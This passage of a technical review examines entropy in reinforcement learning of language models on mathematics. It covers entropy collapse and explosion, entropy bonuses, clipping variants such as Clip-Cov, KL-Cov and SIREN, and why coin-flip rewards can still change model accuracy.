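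Ma and colleagues argue that overconfidence follows from the reward. They claim to prove that any policy that maximises expected correctness without an entropy term gives all its probability to a single correct response. This is too strong, because a policy that gives ten correct responses a probability of 10 per cent each also earns the maximum reward of 1. A correctness reward doesn't favour one correct response over several, but it doesn't protect variety either. Variety can then shrink by chance, because a correct method that happens to be missing from a group of sampled responses receives no direct reinforcement.

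A model can also become more certain of the wrong answer in the course of a single response. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.5 on the right answer and 0.5 on a wrong one, and after a few lines of reasoning it has 0.1 and 0.9. Its entropy over answers has fallen from 0.69 to 0.33, but it has moved away from the right answer. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, measured how often the two changes go together. They estimated the answer distribution at several points in each response, then correlated its entropy with the negative log-probability of the right answer. A positive correlation means that the right answer tends to become more likely as entropy falls. These are some of the averages:

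| Model | GSM8K | MATH (algebra) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | −0.32 | −0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 7B | 0.80 | −0.77 |

Later training on instructions or reasoning generally strengthened the relation, and it was weaker on harder problems. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues suggest that the relation breaks down when problems exceed the model's ability. This explanation is less convincing for the last row, since that model specialises in reasoning.

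The contrast between the Qwen and Llama base models fits EMPO's failure to converge on Llama models without instruction training. However, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B has a clearly positive correlation, and Agarwal and colleagues' entropy rewards hardly improved that model. So falling entropy can accompany progress within a response even when confidence is not a useful training reward.

### Collapse with rising entropy

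Entropy can rise as well as fall when training with correct labels goes wrong. In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied runs in which the reward collapsed, meaning that it dropped below half its current value within 50 gradient steps and stayed there for at least ten. They trained Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B on mathematics, and Qwen3-4B also on OTT-QA, a set of questions about tables and text. For each of the four combinations of model and data, they chose settings that led to a collapse. Entropy rose sharply each time, and the collapse came after about 160 steps in the fastest case and 500 to 600 in the slowest.

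The rise could have been only a symptom, so YSS and colleagues intervened. For each token, they estimated how much its update would change entropy, using a first-order formula that leaves out effects on other contexts. They then compared three kinds of training:

| Updates removed | Result in all four settings |
|---|---|
| None | Entropy rose and the reward collapsed |
| Those predicted to raise entropy substantially | No collapse before the run ended |
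| Those predicted to raise or lower entropy substantially | Entropy rose and the reward collapsed earlier than with no removal |

The third kind of training discards more updates than the second, so training less can't alone explain why the second is stable. With Gemma3-4B on MATH-500, removing both kinds of update made training collapse earlier, at about step 250. This is better evidence of cause than a correlation over training steps, because the only difference was which updates YSS and colleagues removed. The evidence applies to settings they chose for being unstable, all with four updates per batch, and doesn't imply that lowering entropy would help a stable run.

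A feedback loop could explain this kind of collapse. Penalising likely tokens in wrong rollouts moves probability to other tokens, many of which make no sense in context. If the model starts to sample them, more rollouts fail, and training then penalises more of the tokens that had kept the text coherent.

Very low and very high entropy can also stop a model from learning. If entropy over answers is very low, the rollouts for a problem all agree, and if entropy is so high that the text is incoherent, they all fail. In both cases the rollouts all get the same reward, so their advantages are zero.

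Yu and colleagues' failed Clip-Cov run shows how hard it is to recover from this state. The 7B model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from over 60 per cent at step 3,600 to 0.2 per cent at step 4,000. Its responses reached the length limit, and the share with a boxed answer fell from 95.2 to 1.0 per cent. Around the time of the failure, most updates had no reward differences for the model to learn from, and accuracy stayed near zero for the rest of the run.

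## Experiments that raise entropy, and how they fail

The runs that held entropy near its starting value showed that preventing its fall need not reduce accuracy. Many researchers have tried to keep entropy high, hoping that a model that keeps trying alternatives will learn more from correct labels. The oldest method, the entropy bonus, works only within a narrow range of settings. Most newer methods are designed to provide the same benefit without the bonus's instability.

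### The plain entropy bonus

*Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied the simplest form of the bonus, which adds $\lambda$ times the average token entropy of each response to the objective. Recent experiments with language models mostly use values of $\lambda$ between 0.001 and 0.005. The gradient helps to explain why $\lambda$ is hard to choose. By the earlier formula for a single logit, raising the logit of token $a$ changes entropy at a rate of $-\pi(a)\,(\log\pi(a) + H)$, so the bonus lowers the logits of tokens with probabilities above $e^{-H}$ and raises the others. With only two tokens, the gradient of entropy with respect to the likelier token's logit is −0.007 when that token has a probability of 0.999. At a probability of 0.9 it is −0.198, almost 29 times as large. The bonus is therefore weakest where the model is nearly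 certain, and the same $\lambda$ has a much stronger effect once the distribution is slightly less concentrated. A value large enough to stop entropy from collapsing can later make it explode.

The entropy bonus pushes the policy towards a flatter distribution in every context. The correctness reward pushes less consistently, because advantages within a group sum to zero, so their effects largely cancel for tokens that appear in both right and wrong rollouts.

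Two other studies show how much the result depends on the setting. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used small training sets of 32 problems from medicine, physics or code, mixed with 384 commonsense questions. *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (Gu, Han and colleagues, 2026) chose $\lambda$ for each model in preliminary runs, looking for a value that visibly raised entropy without destabilising training.

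| Study | Model | $\lambda$ | Entropy during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.001 | Falls early, much as without a bonus |
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.005 | Explodes by step 40 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.001 | Explodes late in training |
| Gu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.002 | Rises, with stable training |
| Gu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 0.005 | Rises, with stable training |

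An entropy coefficient of 0.001 did almost nothing in one study and made entropy explode in another, while 0.005 worked for one model but ruined another. The studies differed in their models, data and batch settings, so a published coefficient is a poor guide to a new run. Gu and colleagues are also inconsistent about their own coefficient, since they also describe 0.001 as the best-tuned value.

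Stable runs gained little accuracy. With $\lambda = 0.001$, Jiang and colleagues' model averaged 44.5 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.2 without the bonus. The whole gain came from the 30 problems of AIME 2024, where accuracy rose from 21.5 to 28.0 per cent. On the other four benchmarks it fell by 0.8 to 2.2 points. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, training with the bonus gave scores of 42.8 per cent in medicine, 34.4 in physics and 38.3 in code. Training without it, on what appears to be the same data, gave 43.0, 35.3 and 37.4.

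A bonus can also shorten responses. *Revisiting LLM Reasoning via Information Bottleneck* (2025) found that a uniform bonus slowed the fall in entropy but led to lower accuracy than other forms of regularisation. The paper's explanation is that flattening the distribution can make the end-of-response token more likely. If that token's probability at each position rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the chance of generating 1,000 tokens without stopping falls from 99 to 37 per cent.

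### What happens in an explosion

Jiang and colleagues examined the model from step 40 of the run with $\lambda = 0.005$, using a question from AIME 2024. Before training, a few sensible tokens had almost all the probability for the first position in the response. By step 40, the distribution was nearly uniform over the vocabulary, and many meaningless tokens ranked near the top. Entropy was high at almost every position, whereas in the original model it was high at only a few, often at words such as "Once" or "Then", where the reasoning could take different directions.

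They attribute the explosion to the large vocabulary, as in the earlier example with 150,000 tokens, and to long responses. One nonsensical token makes the next one harder to predict, so uncertainty spreads along the response. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) likewise reports that entropy collapses under GRPO and explodes when the objective also maximises entropy.

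Correct labels should limit the rise in entropy somewhat, because incoherent responses earn no reward. But once all the rollouts for a problem fail, only the entropy bonus and any KL penalty still change the model, so an entropy explosion is unlikely to reverse on its own.

### One training problem, with and without a reward

The plain bonus looks most useful in an experiment with a single training problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the question about wind pressure on a sail that Gao and colleagues also used. With only the correctness reward, the best score on MATH-500 was 71.8 per cent. Adding the bonus with $\lambda = 0.001$ raised it to 75.6. When training also included weight decay and a KL penalty, the same bonus raised the score from 70.8 to 74.8, but tripling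 $\lambda$ reduced it to 73.6.

The bonus probably helps here because the model soon solves the problem almost every time. Training accuracy levelled off before step 100, and when all eight rollouts are right, the reward has no effect. The bonus keeps the solutions varied enough that some fail, so the reward still has an effect. Without the bonus, test accuracy hardly improved after step 150. The bonus added 2.3 points to the average over six benchmarks, and sampling the rollouts at a higher temperature added another 0.8.

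Wang, Yang and colleagues then removed the reward and trained on the bonus alone. The direction is easy to mistake, because they call the term an "entropy loss" and give it a coefficient of −0.001. Training minimises the total loss, so a negative coefficient raises entropy. In the notation used here, $\lambda$ is +0.001 and $w$ is 0. The experiment is entropy maximisation, the opposite of Gao and colleagues' method, and it also raised scores at first:

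| Model | Steps | MATH-500 before (%) | After (%) | Six-benchmark average before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20 | 36.0 | 63.4 | 17.6 | 25.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 10 | 40.8 | 47.8 | 17.5 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4 | 51.0 | 57.2 | 22.4 | 25.0 |

The gains did not last. With further training, the 1.5B model's output became random and its accuracy quickly fell to zero.

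Tianle Wang, of the CityU Miao Lab, repeated the experiment on the 1.5B model with the original code. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 39.8 per cent to a peak of 63.8 per cent at step 60. The trained model did better at a temperature of 0 than at 0.6, so the gain doesn't come from more varied sampling during the test. Raising entropy in a single context brings the tokens' probabilities closer together without changing their order, so this alone would not change the text produced at a temperature of 0 (greedy decoding). The improvement must come from changes to the parameters that all contexts share.

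Wang, Yang and colleagues suspect that the training repaired the format of the responses. When they trained the same model on about 1,200 problems with a reward for format alone and no entropy bonus, it reached 61.4 per cent, close to the result of raising entropy. Only 60 per cent of the original model's responses to MATH-500 contained a boxed answer, and about 40 per cent ended in repetition. Missing boxes alone do not explain the low score, because a judge model that ignored boxes found a correct answer in 35.8 per cent of the responses, almost exactly the share that the usual scoring program had accepted. Many responses probably never reached an answer, and a small disturbance to the model may have been enough to stop the repetition.

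The low starting scores also make the gain look larger than it is. The best score in a run with every loss term switched off was 39.8 per cent, the same as Tianle Wang's starting score. Measured from 39.8, the gain is about 24 points rather than 27.4. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 57.2 after training, which is below the 64.3 that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for the untrained model.

Gao and colleagues minimised entropy on this problem and also improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Since opposite objectives both helped models from the same series, the early gains are probably better evidence of how easily those models' default behaviour can be improved than of whether entropy should be raised or lowered.

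### Raising the upper clipping limit

Other methods leave the objective without an entropy term and change the updates that cause entropy to fall. DAPO raises the upper clipping limit, which holds back unlikely tokens far more than likely ones. It separates the two ends of the interval, so the clipped ratio becomes

$$\text{clip}(\rho_t,\ 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\ 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}), \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{low}} = 0.2,\quad \varepsilon_{\text{high}} = 0.28$$

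The limit for a token with a probability of 0.01 rises from 0.012 to 0.0128. This small difference compounds over many batches. A token that reached the limit every time would take 22 batches to rise from 0.01 to above 0.5 with the old limit and 16 with the new one. The lower clipping range stays at 0.2 because a wider one would let training suppress tokens more quickly.

The raised limit doesn't help an unlikely token that the model never samples in a correct rollout. It also isn't enough to keep entropy up. Jiang and colleagues used an upper limit of 0.28 in their Qwen experiments, and entropy still fell early in training without a stronger intervention. In *Recipe*, a documentation page for the training library verl, Qwen2.5-7B averages 38.6 per cent on seven mathematics benchmarks with GRPO and 38.8 per cent with the raised limit.

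### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues' methods act on the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance between log-probability and advantage. For each sampled token, they calculate

$$c_t = \big(\log\pi(y_t) - \overline{\log\pi}\big)\,\big(A_t - \overline{A}\big)$$

where the bars denote averages over the batch. Clip-Cov randomly picks a small number of tokens with high values and removes their gradients. KL-Cov ranks all tokens by this value and, for those at the top, adds a penalty for moving away from the policy that produced the rollouts. In Liu and colleagues' version, it applies to the top 0.02 per cent.

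A high value can come from a likely token in a correct rollout or an unlikely one in a wrong rollout, but the highest values come mostly from unlikely tokens. Suppose the average log-probability is −0.3 and the average advantage is zero. A token with probability 0.99 and advantage +1.73 has a value of 0.50, while a token with probability 0.001 and advantage −0.58 has a value of 3.83. Log-probabilities can't exceed zero, so a likely token's value can't be much higher than in this example, but an unlikely token's can. The methods therefore mainly protect unlikely tokens from being penalised. This keeps alternatives available, but some of the protected tokens are mistakes.

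verl reports that KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as GRPO did once GRPO's entropy had levelled off. Cui and colleagues found that KL-Cov raised average accuracy over GRPO by 2.0 points with a 7B model and 6.4 with a 32B model. Clip-Cov raised the 7B model's score from 9.6 to 15.8 per cent on AIME 2025 and from 78.8 to 80.4 on MATH-500.

Tests by other groups, all on models of 7B or smaller, found less benefit. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, KL-Cov scored 0.3 points above the baseline and Clip-Cov scored 1.2 below it. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, KL-Cov scored higher than training without an entropy method by 1.0 points in medicine, 0.2 in physics and 1.2 in code. The larger gain at 32B may depend on model size, but these tests can't show whether it does because they included no models that large.

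### Entropy-shaped advantages

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, raise each token's advantage by an amount that grows with the entropy at that position, up to a fixed fraction of the advantage's size. This cap prevents a negative advantage from becoming positive. If the fraction is one half, an advantage of +1.73 can rise to at most +2.60, and one of −0.58 to at most −0.29.

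The main difference from an entropy bonus is that training treats the added amount as a constant, so no gradient pushes the distribution to become flatter. If the model samples "However" at an uncertain point in a correct solution, the method makes "However" more likely there than ordinary GRPO would. Repeated updates can make the model more certain at that point, which shrinks the added amount. The method can therefore lower entropy where it acts.

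Cheng and colleagues describe the aim of their method as longer and deeper reasoning, not greater uncertainty. They report improvements in pass@k even at very large $k$. Jiang and colleagues measured single answers and majority votes, and found that the method scored slightly below the baseline on both.

### Bonuses restricted to likely tokens

Shen's method keeps the bonus but stops it from rewarding nonsense. It computes entropy over a smaller set of tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1, and adjusts $\lambda$ during training.

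Jiang and colleagues combine a similar restriction with two others in a method called SIREN. At each position, the method computes entropy over only the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold. For example, suppose the threshold is 0.9 and two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, with the remaining 0.1 spread over the rest of the vocabulary. SIREN rescales the two to 0.67 and 0.33 and computes an entropy of 0.64. Moving probability to the other tokens adds nothing to this entropy as long as they stay outside the set.

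SIREN also applies the bonus only at the positions with the highest entropy in each response. Finally, it replaces the instruction to maximise entropy with a target. If $\bar H$ is the average of the selected entropies and $H_0$ is its value at the start of training, the objective becomes

$$J - \lambda\,(\bar H - H_0)^2$$

This raises entropy when it is below the starting value and lowers it when it is above. The comparison below uses Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

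| Training | Single answers (%) | Majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dr.GRPO | 44.2 | 48.7 |
| Plain bonus, $\lambda = 0.001$ | 44.5 | 49.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 43.0 | 48.2 |
| KL-Cov | 44.5 | 49.5 |
| Entropy-shaped advantage | 43.5 | 46.4 |
| SIREN | 46.1 | 54.6 |
| SIREN without the target | 30.6 | 44.3 |
| The target alone | 43.6 | 52.3 |

The target matters most. Without it, entropy became far too high even at $\lambda = 0.0001$, although the bonus still covered only likely tokens. This restriction can fail because the set of likely tokens grows as the distribution flattens. For example, if 20 tokens each have a probability of 0.05, a cumulative probability threshold of 0.9 admits 18 of them.

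SIREN's lead over Dr.GRPO in majority voting is less certain than the averages suggest, because about four fifths of it comes from solving seven more of the 60 problems in AIME 2024 and 2025. On single answers, SIREN gains 1.9 points over Dr.GRPO.

Researchers also disagree about which token positions to target. SIREN acts on positions that already have high entropy, because the reasoning can branch there. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* argues that low-entropy positions need targeted treatment because they restrict exploration most directly.

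Liu and colleagues' method, HEAL, takes its reference from another domain. It records the sequence of token entropies in each response and gives an extra reward if that sequence is closer to those from commonsense questions than to those from other responses in the target domain. HEAL beat the plain bonus, the raised clipping limit and KL-Cov in medicine, physics and code. It scored 1.6, 1.9 and 3.9 points higher than training on the same data without the extra reward.

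Liu and colleagues say that HEAL's reward aligns both the level and the pattern of entropy, but their formula mostly compares the pattern. Before measuring similarity, it applies a softmax to each entropy sequence, which removes any constant difference between them. The sequences (0.1, 0.5, 0.1) and (1.1, 1.5, 1.1) therefore count as identical. If HEAL helps, higher entropy is unlikely to be the whole reason.

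### Treating right and wrong rollouts differently

The average entropy includes variety among correct solutions, which may be worth keeping, and variety among mistakes, which usually isn't. Gu and colleagues tried to control the two separately by changing the advantages. If a fraction $p$ of the rollouts is correct, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{right}} = \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{\beta_{\text{pos}}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{\beta_{\text{neg}}}$$

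Setting both exponents to 0.5 gives GRPO. Setting both to 0 gives every correct rollout +1 and every wrong one −1, a version of REINFORCE that served as their baseline. They then changed one exponent at a time. For groups of eight rollouts, the advantages of right and wrong rollouts are:

| Exponents ($\beta_{\text{pos}}$, $\beta_{\text{neg}}$) | One right out of eight | Seven right out of eight |
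|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | +1.00 and −1.00 | +1.00 and −1.00 |
| 0.5, 0 | +2.65 and −1.00 | +0.38 and −1.00 |
| 0, 0.5 | +1.00 and −0.38 | +1.00 and −2.65 |

Raising $\beta_{\text{pos}}$ gives more weight to rare successes and less to common ones. Rare successes tend to contain choices to which the model assigns low probability, and rewarding those raises entropy. Raising $\beta_{\text{neg}}$ does the same for failures, and penalising unlikely choices lowers entropy. Gu and colleagues prove that, to first order, small increases in the two exponents have opposite effects on entropy. Their measurements on three models gave the signs that this explanation predicts.

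Both changes improved accuracy in training runs with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-4B. Raising $\beta_{\text{pos}}$ to 0.5 kept entropy above the baseline and left fewer problems on which every rollout failed. Raising $\beta_{\text{neg}}$ to 0.5 kept entropy below the baseline, and the model's correct responses gained more probability at each update. This benefit disappeared when $\beta_{\text{neg}}$ was raised to 0.75, probably because the penalties for common mistakes were too weak. A plain bonus also raised entropy, but accuracy stayed lower than with the higher $\beta_{\text{pos}}$, and the share of problems with no correct rollout hardly changed.

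Gu and colleagues call the entropy that the first change preserves "productive" and the entropy that the second removes "noisy". Their evidence does not fully support these labels, because the entropy they plot is an average over all responses. Changing the exponents also changes how much the model learns from easy and hard problems, which could improve accuracy by itself. The experiments show that accuracy can improve whether entropy rises or falls, depending on which updates cause the change. The full method, AsymGRPO, tunes the two exponents separately and outperformed strong baselines on five mathematics benchmarks.

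*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* proposes a simpler form of asymmetric control. Tokens with positive advantages cause most of the fall in entropy, so its method adjusts their weight in the loss during training. Lowering this weight slows the decline in entropy without rewarding random tokens.

### Single answers, repeated sampling and the cost of tuning

With correct labels, raising entropy usually adds little to the accuracy of single answers. Most of the methods in Jiang and colleagues' comparison scored within about a point of the baseline, and much of the gain from the plain entropy bonus and from SIREN came from small benchmarks. The main exception is KL-Cov, which gained 6.4 points with a 32B model.

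The case is stronger for repeated sampling. Jiang and colleagues found that pass@16 on validation problems fell during training with Dr.GRPO and with the weak bonus, but rose with SIREN. SIREN's advantage in pass@k grew with $k$ on MATH-500, AMC and OlympiadBench, although some other methods did slightly better on AIME 2024. In Liu and colleagues' code experiments, HEAL beat the plain bonus by 1.8 points in pass@1 on HumanEval Plus and by 4.2 points in pass@10 on LiveCodeBench. The benchmarks differ, so the number of samples may explain only part of that contrast.

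Sampling more randomly after training does not provide the same benefit. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that raising a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's improved pass@k slightly, but not to the base model's level. A higher temperature makes every unlikely token more probable, including mistakes, and does not restore the particular solutions that training has made rare. Methods that preserve variety therefore have to act during training.

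The plain bonus needs the most tuning, because a value of $\lambda$ that works for one model can ruin another's training, and an entropy explosion may appear only late in a run. A target for entropy makes failure less likely but adds more settings to tune. SIREN, for example, needs a probability threshold, a share of positions and a weight. Jiang and colleagues also chose each model's best checkpoint by its accuracy on validation problems. Someone with correct labels can run such a search, and it is most likely to be worthwhile when the model will get several attempts at each problem.

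## Random rewards: gains without information

A reward assigned by coin flip contains no information about which answers are right, so any reliable gain from training on it must come from the algorithm or the starting model. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues reported that training with coin-flip rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct labels (28.8 in another version of the results). One proposed explanation is that clipping lowers entropy even when the rewards are random, and that lower entropy improves accuracy.

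### Why the average update should be zero

With a random reward, the advantage $A_i$ is independent of the response $y_i$, so the average policy gradient splits into two factors:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}[A_i]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\big] = 0$$

GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't change this. The advantages in a group sum to zero and every rollout has the same chance of each value, so each advantage averages to zero even if the coin is biased. The covariance formula likewise predicts no change in entropy, because the advantages are unrelated to the log-probabilities.

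Random advantages average zero, but they still change the model. Chen and colleagues calculate that in groups of 16, a random advantage has an average absolute value of 0.967, almost the same as when correct labels mark half the rollouts right. Each update therefore moves the model in some direction, and accuracy can rise in one run and fall in another. Average accuracy across runs can also change, because many different disturbances might improve a model whose default behaviour is poor, such as one that often repeats itself.

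### Gains by model family

Shao and colleagues trained ten models with GRPO for 300 steps on DeepScaleR, a collection of competition problems:

| Starting model | Effect of random rewards |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +21.4 points on MATH-500, +10.2 on AIME 2024 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Gains only after 100 steps, with +4.9 points on AMC |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B and 7B | No consistent gain, although all the other rewards helped |
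| OLMo-2-7B, base and fine-tuned | Little change |
| Four Llama 3 models | Little gain or a loss |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved about as much when responses were rewarded with a probability of 0.001, 0.3 or 0.7 as it did with 0.5, though at different speeds. At 0.001, a group of 16 responses has unequal rewards only 1.6 per cent of the time, so very few problems affect each update. At 0, all the advantages are zero, and the model didn't change.

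Much of the 21.4-point gain comes from the low starting score of 49.4. Measured from the standardised starting score of 64.3, the gain is 6.5 points. Without any training, the prompt of placeholder text had raised the model's score almost as much as training with coin-flip rewards did. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models, rewards other than correct labels changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

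Shao and colleagues found a habit that random rewards might strengthen, which they call code reasoning. The model writes Python as part of its solution, although it can't run the code. Before training, 65 per cent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 responses contained code. These were right 60.9 per cent of the time, and the rest 28.0 per cent. Training with random or wrong rewards raised the share with code to about 90 per cent or more. Prompts and rewards that directly encouraged code also improved the score.

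However, more frequent use of code can't explain the whole gain. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, using code in every response would have raised the score from 49.4 to only 60.9. The model reached 70.8, so accuracy must also have improved on responses with code, responses without it, or both.

The first version of the paper did not settle what caused the gains. The 2026 version attributes them to clipping, which can strengthen the model's existing behaviour. Because the upper clipping limit restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones, random rewards might favour common behaviour, such as writing code, over rare alternatives.

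*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) instead attributes the gains to memorised answers, which is plausible given Wu and colleagues' evidence that Qwen had memorised many MATH-500 problems. It tries to locate the network layers that retrieve these answers. For these tests, it treats any question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. But better formatting or less repetition could also turn a wrong answer into a right one, so selecting questions this way partly assumes the explanation being tested.

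### Two equally good arms

In *Heuristics Considered Harmful*, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025) used random rewards to compare training algorithms. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH with two methods that follow the policy gradient closely, RLOO and REBEL, and two that add clipping, PPO and GRPO. Accuracy stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL but changed considerably with PPO and GRPO. GRPO improved the model with one random seed and made it worse with another.

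Oertell and colleagues then replaced the language model with a two-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers. Both levers gave the same average reward. Plain REINFORCE favoured neither, but GRPO drifted towards whichever lever the starting policy already favoured. Oertell and colleagues attribute this drift to heuristics such as clipping and normalisation. If a coin flip with the same odds decides the reward for each lever, normalisation alone can't cause an average drift on the first step of a batch. Clipping is then the likelier cause, because its upper limit holds back the rarer choice more.

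The bandit shows that GRPO can sharpen a policy without any information about which choice is better, but not that sharpening improves performance in mathematics. Two seeds gave opposite results, which suggests that much of the change in the language model was due to chance.

Oertell and colleagues' language-model results are also hard to compare with Shao and colleagues'. Chen and colleagues point out that Oertell and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens and used half as many problems per batch and a fifth of the learning rate. A lower learning rate makes any drift slower. Chen and colleagues also say that Shao and colleagues' prompt lacked the instruction to box the final answer, but Shao and colleagues say their system prompt included it.

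### What each clipping limit does to entropy

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) explains how the two ends of the clipping interval affect entropy. The explanation depends on how concentrated a language model's predictions are. When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answered GSM8K problems, one token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78 per cent of positions before training and at 92 per cent after 360 steps.

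Such a likely token can't reach the upper limit, so clipping acts mainly on the unlikely alternatives. The upper limit removes the incentive to make them even more likely, which lowers entropy compared with training without that limit. The lower limit removes the incentive to suppress them further, which raises entropy. With both limits set at 0.2, the upper one had the stronger effect and entropy fell. One reason may be that an unlikely token's logit has to rise by only 0.18 to reach the upper limit, but has to fall by 0.22 to reach the lower one.

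The proof covers a simplified update based on a single sampled token, so Park and colleagues also tested the effect in a real network. They gave a model one ordinary update, copied its complete training state, and applied the next update with the upper clipping limit, the lower one, both or neither. These updates used correct labels. Adding the upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015 nats, and adding the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006. Because everything else was identical, this is strong evidence that clipping itself changes entropy.

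The effect disappeared in a network with random weights, whose predictions are nearly uniform. Its entropy varied by less than 0.0001 nats over 30 passes through GSM8K with random rewards, even though Park and colleagues had tightened the clipping limits to 0.02 to make any clipping happen.

Random rewards with equal clipping limits lowered entropy in small pretrained Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. Biased coins and rewards drawn from a normal distribution had the same effect on the Qwen model. Park and colleagues suggest that the main effect of random rewards is to minimise entropy, which in turn influences reasoning, but they report entropy, not accuracy, for these runs. If entropy falls in all three families while the gains Shao and colleagues found are largely confined to Qwen, lower entropy can't be enough to produce those gains.

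Park and colleagues measured accuracy with correct labels. Removing the upper limit when training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct raised average pass@32 on four mathematics benchmarks from 53.5 to 58.5 per cent, while average accuracy hardly changed (38.0 and 38.2). Removing the lower limit reduced both measures. Across 15 combinations of limits on a smaller model, higher entropy was associated with higher pass@32 but had no clear relation to average accuracy.

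### Entropy with and without clipping

Chen and colleagues studied what remains when clipping is switched off. For a choice between two options with probabilities $\beta$ and $1-\beta$, they derive the average entropy change from one update with random rewards, group size $G$ and step size $\eta$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta H] \approx -\,\frac{1-2^{1-G}}{2G}\,\eta^2\,\Phi(\beta), \qquad \Phi(\beta) = 1 + (1-2\beta)\log\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

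The average change in entropy is proportional to $\eta^2$ because the first-order effect, which the covariance formula describes, averages to zero. Entropy falls on average when $\beta$ lies between 0.176 and 0.824, where $\Phi$ is positive. Outside that range, the policy is already skewed and entropy rises on average.

This happens because a random reward shifts the log-odds, $\log(\beta/(1-\beta))$, up or down equally often, but equal shifts can change entropy by different amounts. Suppose the shift is 1 in either direction. From $\beta = 0.6$, the probability becomes 0.80 or 0.36, and average entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.57 nats. From $\beta = 0.95$, it becomes 0.98 or 0.87. Entropy is already low there, so the downward shift raises it more than the upward shift lowers it, and the average rises from 0.20 to 0.24 nats.

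Chen and colleagues proved the result for a single decision. To see which case applies to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they sampled 64 responses to each of 500 problems, treated each response as one choice and estimated the general form of $\Phi$. The estimate was negative for 358 problems, and a negative value predicts rising entropy. Sixty-four samples describe a distribution over long texts only roughly, but entropy did rise in the training runs without clipping, as predicted.

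For clipped training, they derive an upper bound on the entropy change. The bound is negative with their experimental settings, so entropy should fall on average, as it did in their runs. Their results fit Park and colleagues' account of the upper limit, but the two groups disagree, mainly about whether the fall in entropy explains the gains in accuracy.

### Accuracy improved without clipping

Chen and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepScaleR with random rewards, using Shao and colleagues' settings except for the prompt. Accuracy on MATH-500 often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. They also tried tighter clipping limits, with six runs for each. Some runs failed, but the successful ones reached about 70 per cent whatever the limit. The gain therefore doesn't require clipping, which is hard to reconcile with Shao and colleagues' explanation. It doesn't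 require a fall in entropy either, because entropy rose in the unclipped runs.

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that clipping is too weak to matter. It affected about 0.1 per cent of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This argument is less convincing than the experiment, because under random rewards the unclipped part points in random directions and largely cancels over many updates, while a small correction that always points the same way accumulates. The total of the random updates grows with the square root of their number, so a consistent correction one seventeenth as large would catch up after about 300 updates.

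The figure of 17 also depends on the assumption that no token has a probability below one in a million. Chen and colleagues use a minimum of one in ten million in their entropy calculation. With that value, the same bound drops to about 0.002 and no longer shows that the correction is small.

Clipping did matter for stability. Without it, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model fine-tuned on worked reasoning, improved from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent on MATH-500 within 100 steps, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and its accuracy dropped sharply. With clipping, the model made a similar gain.

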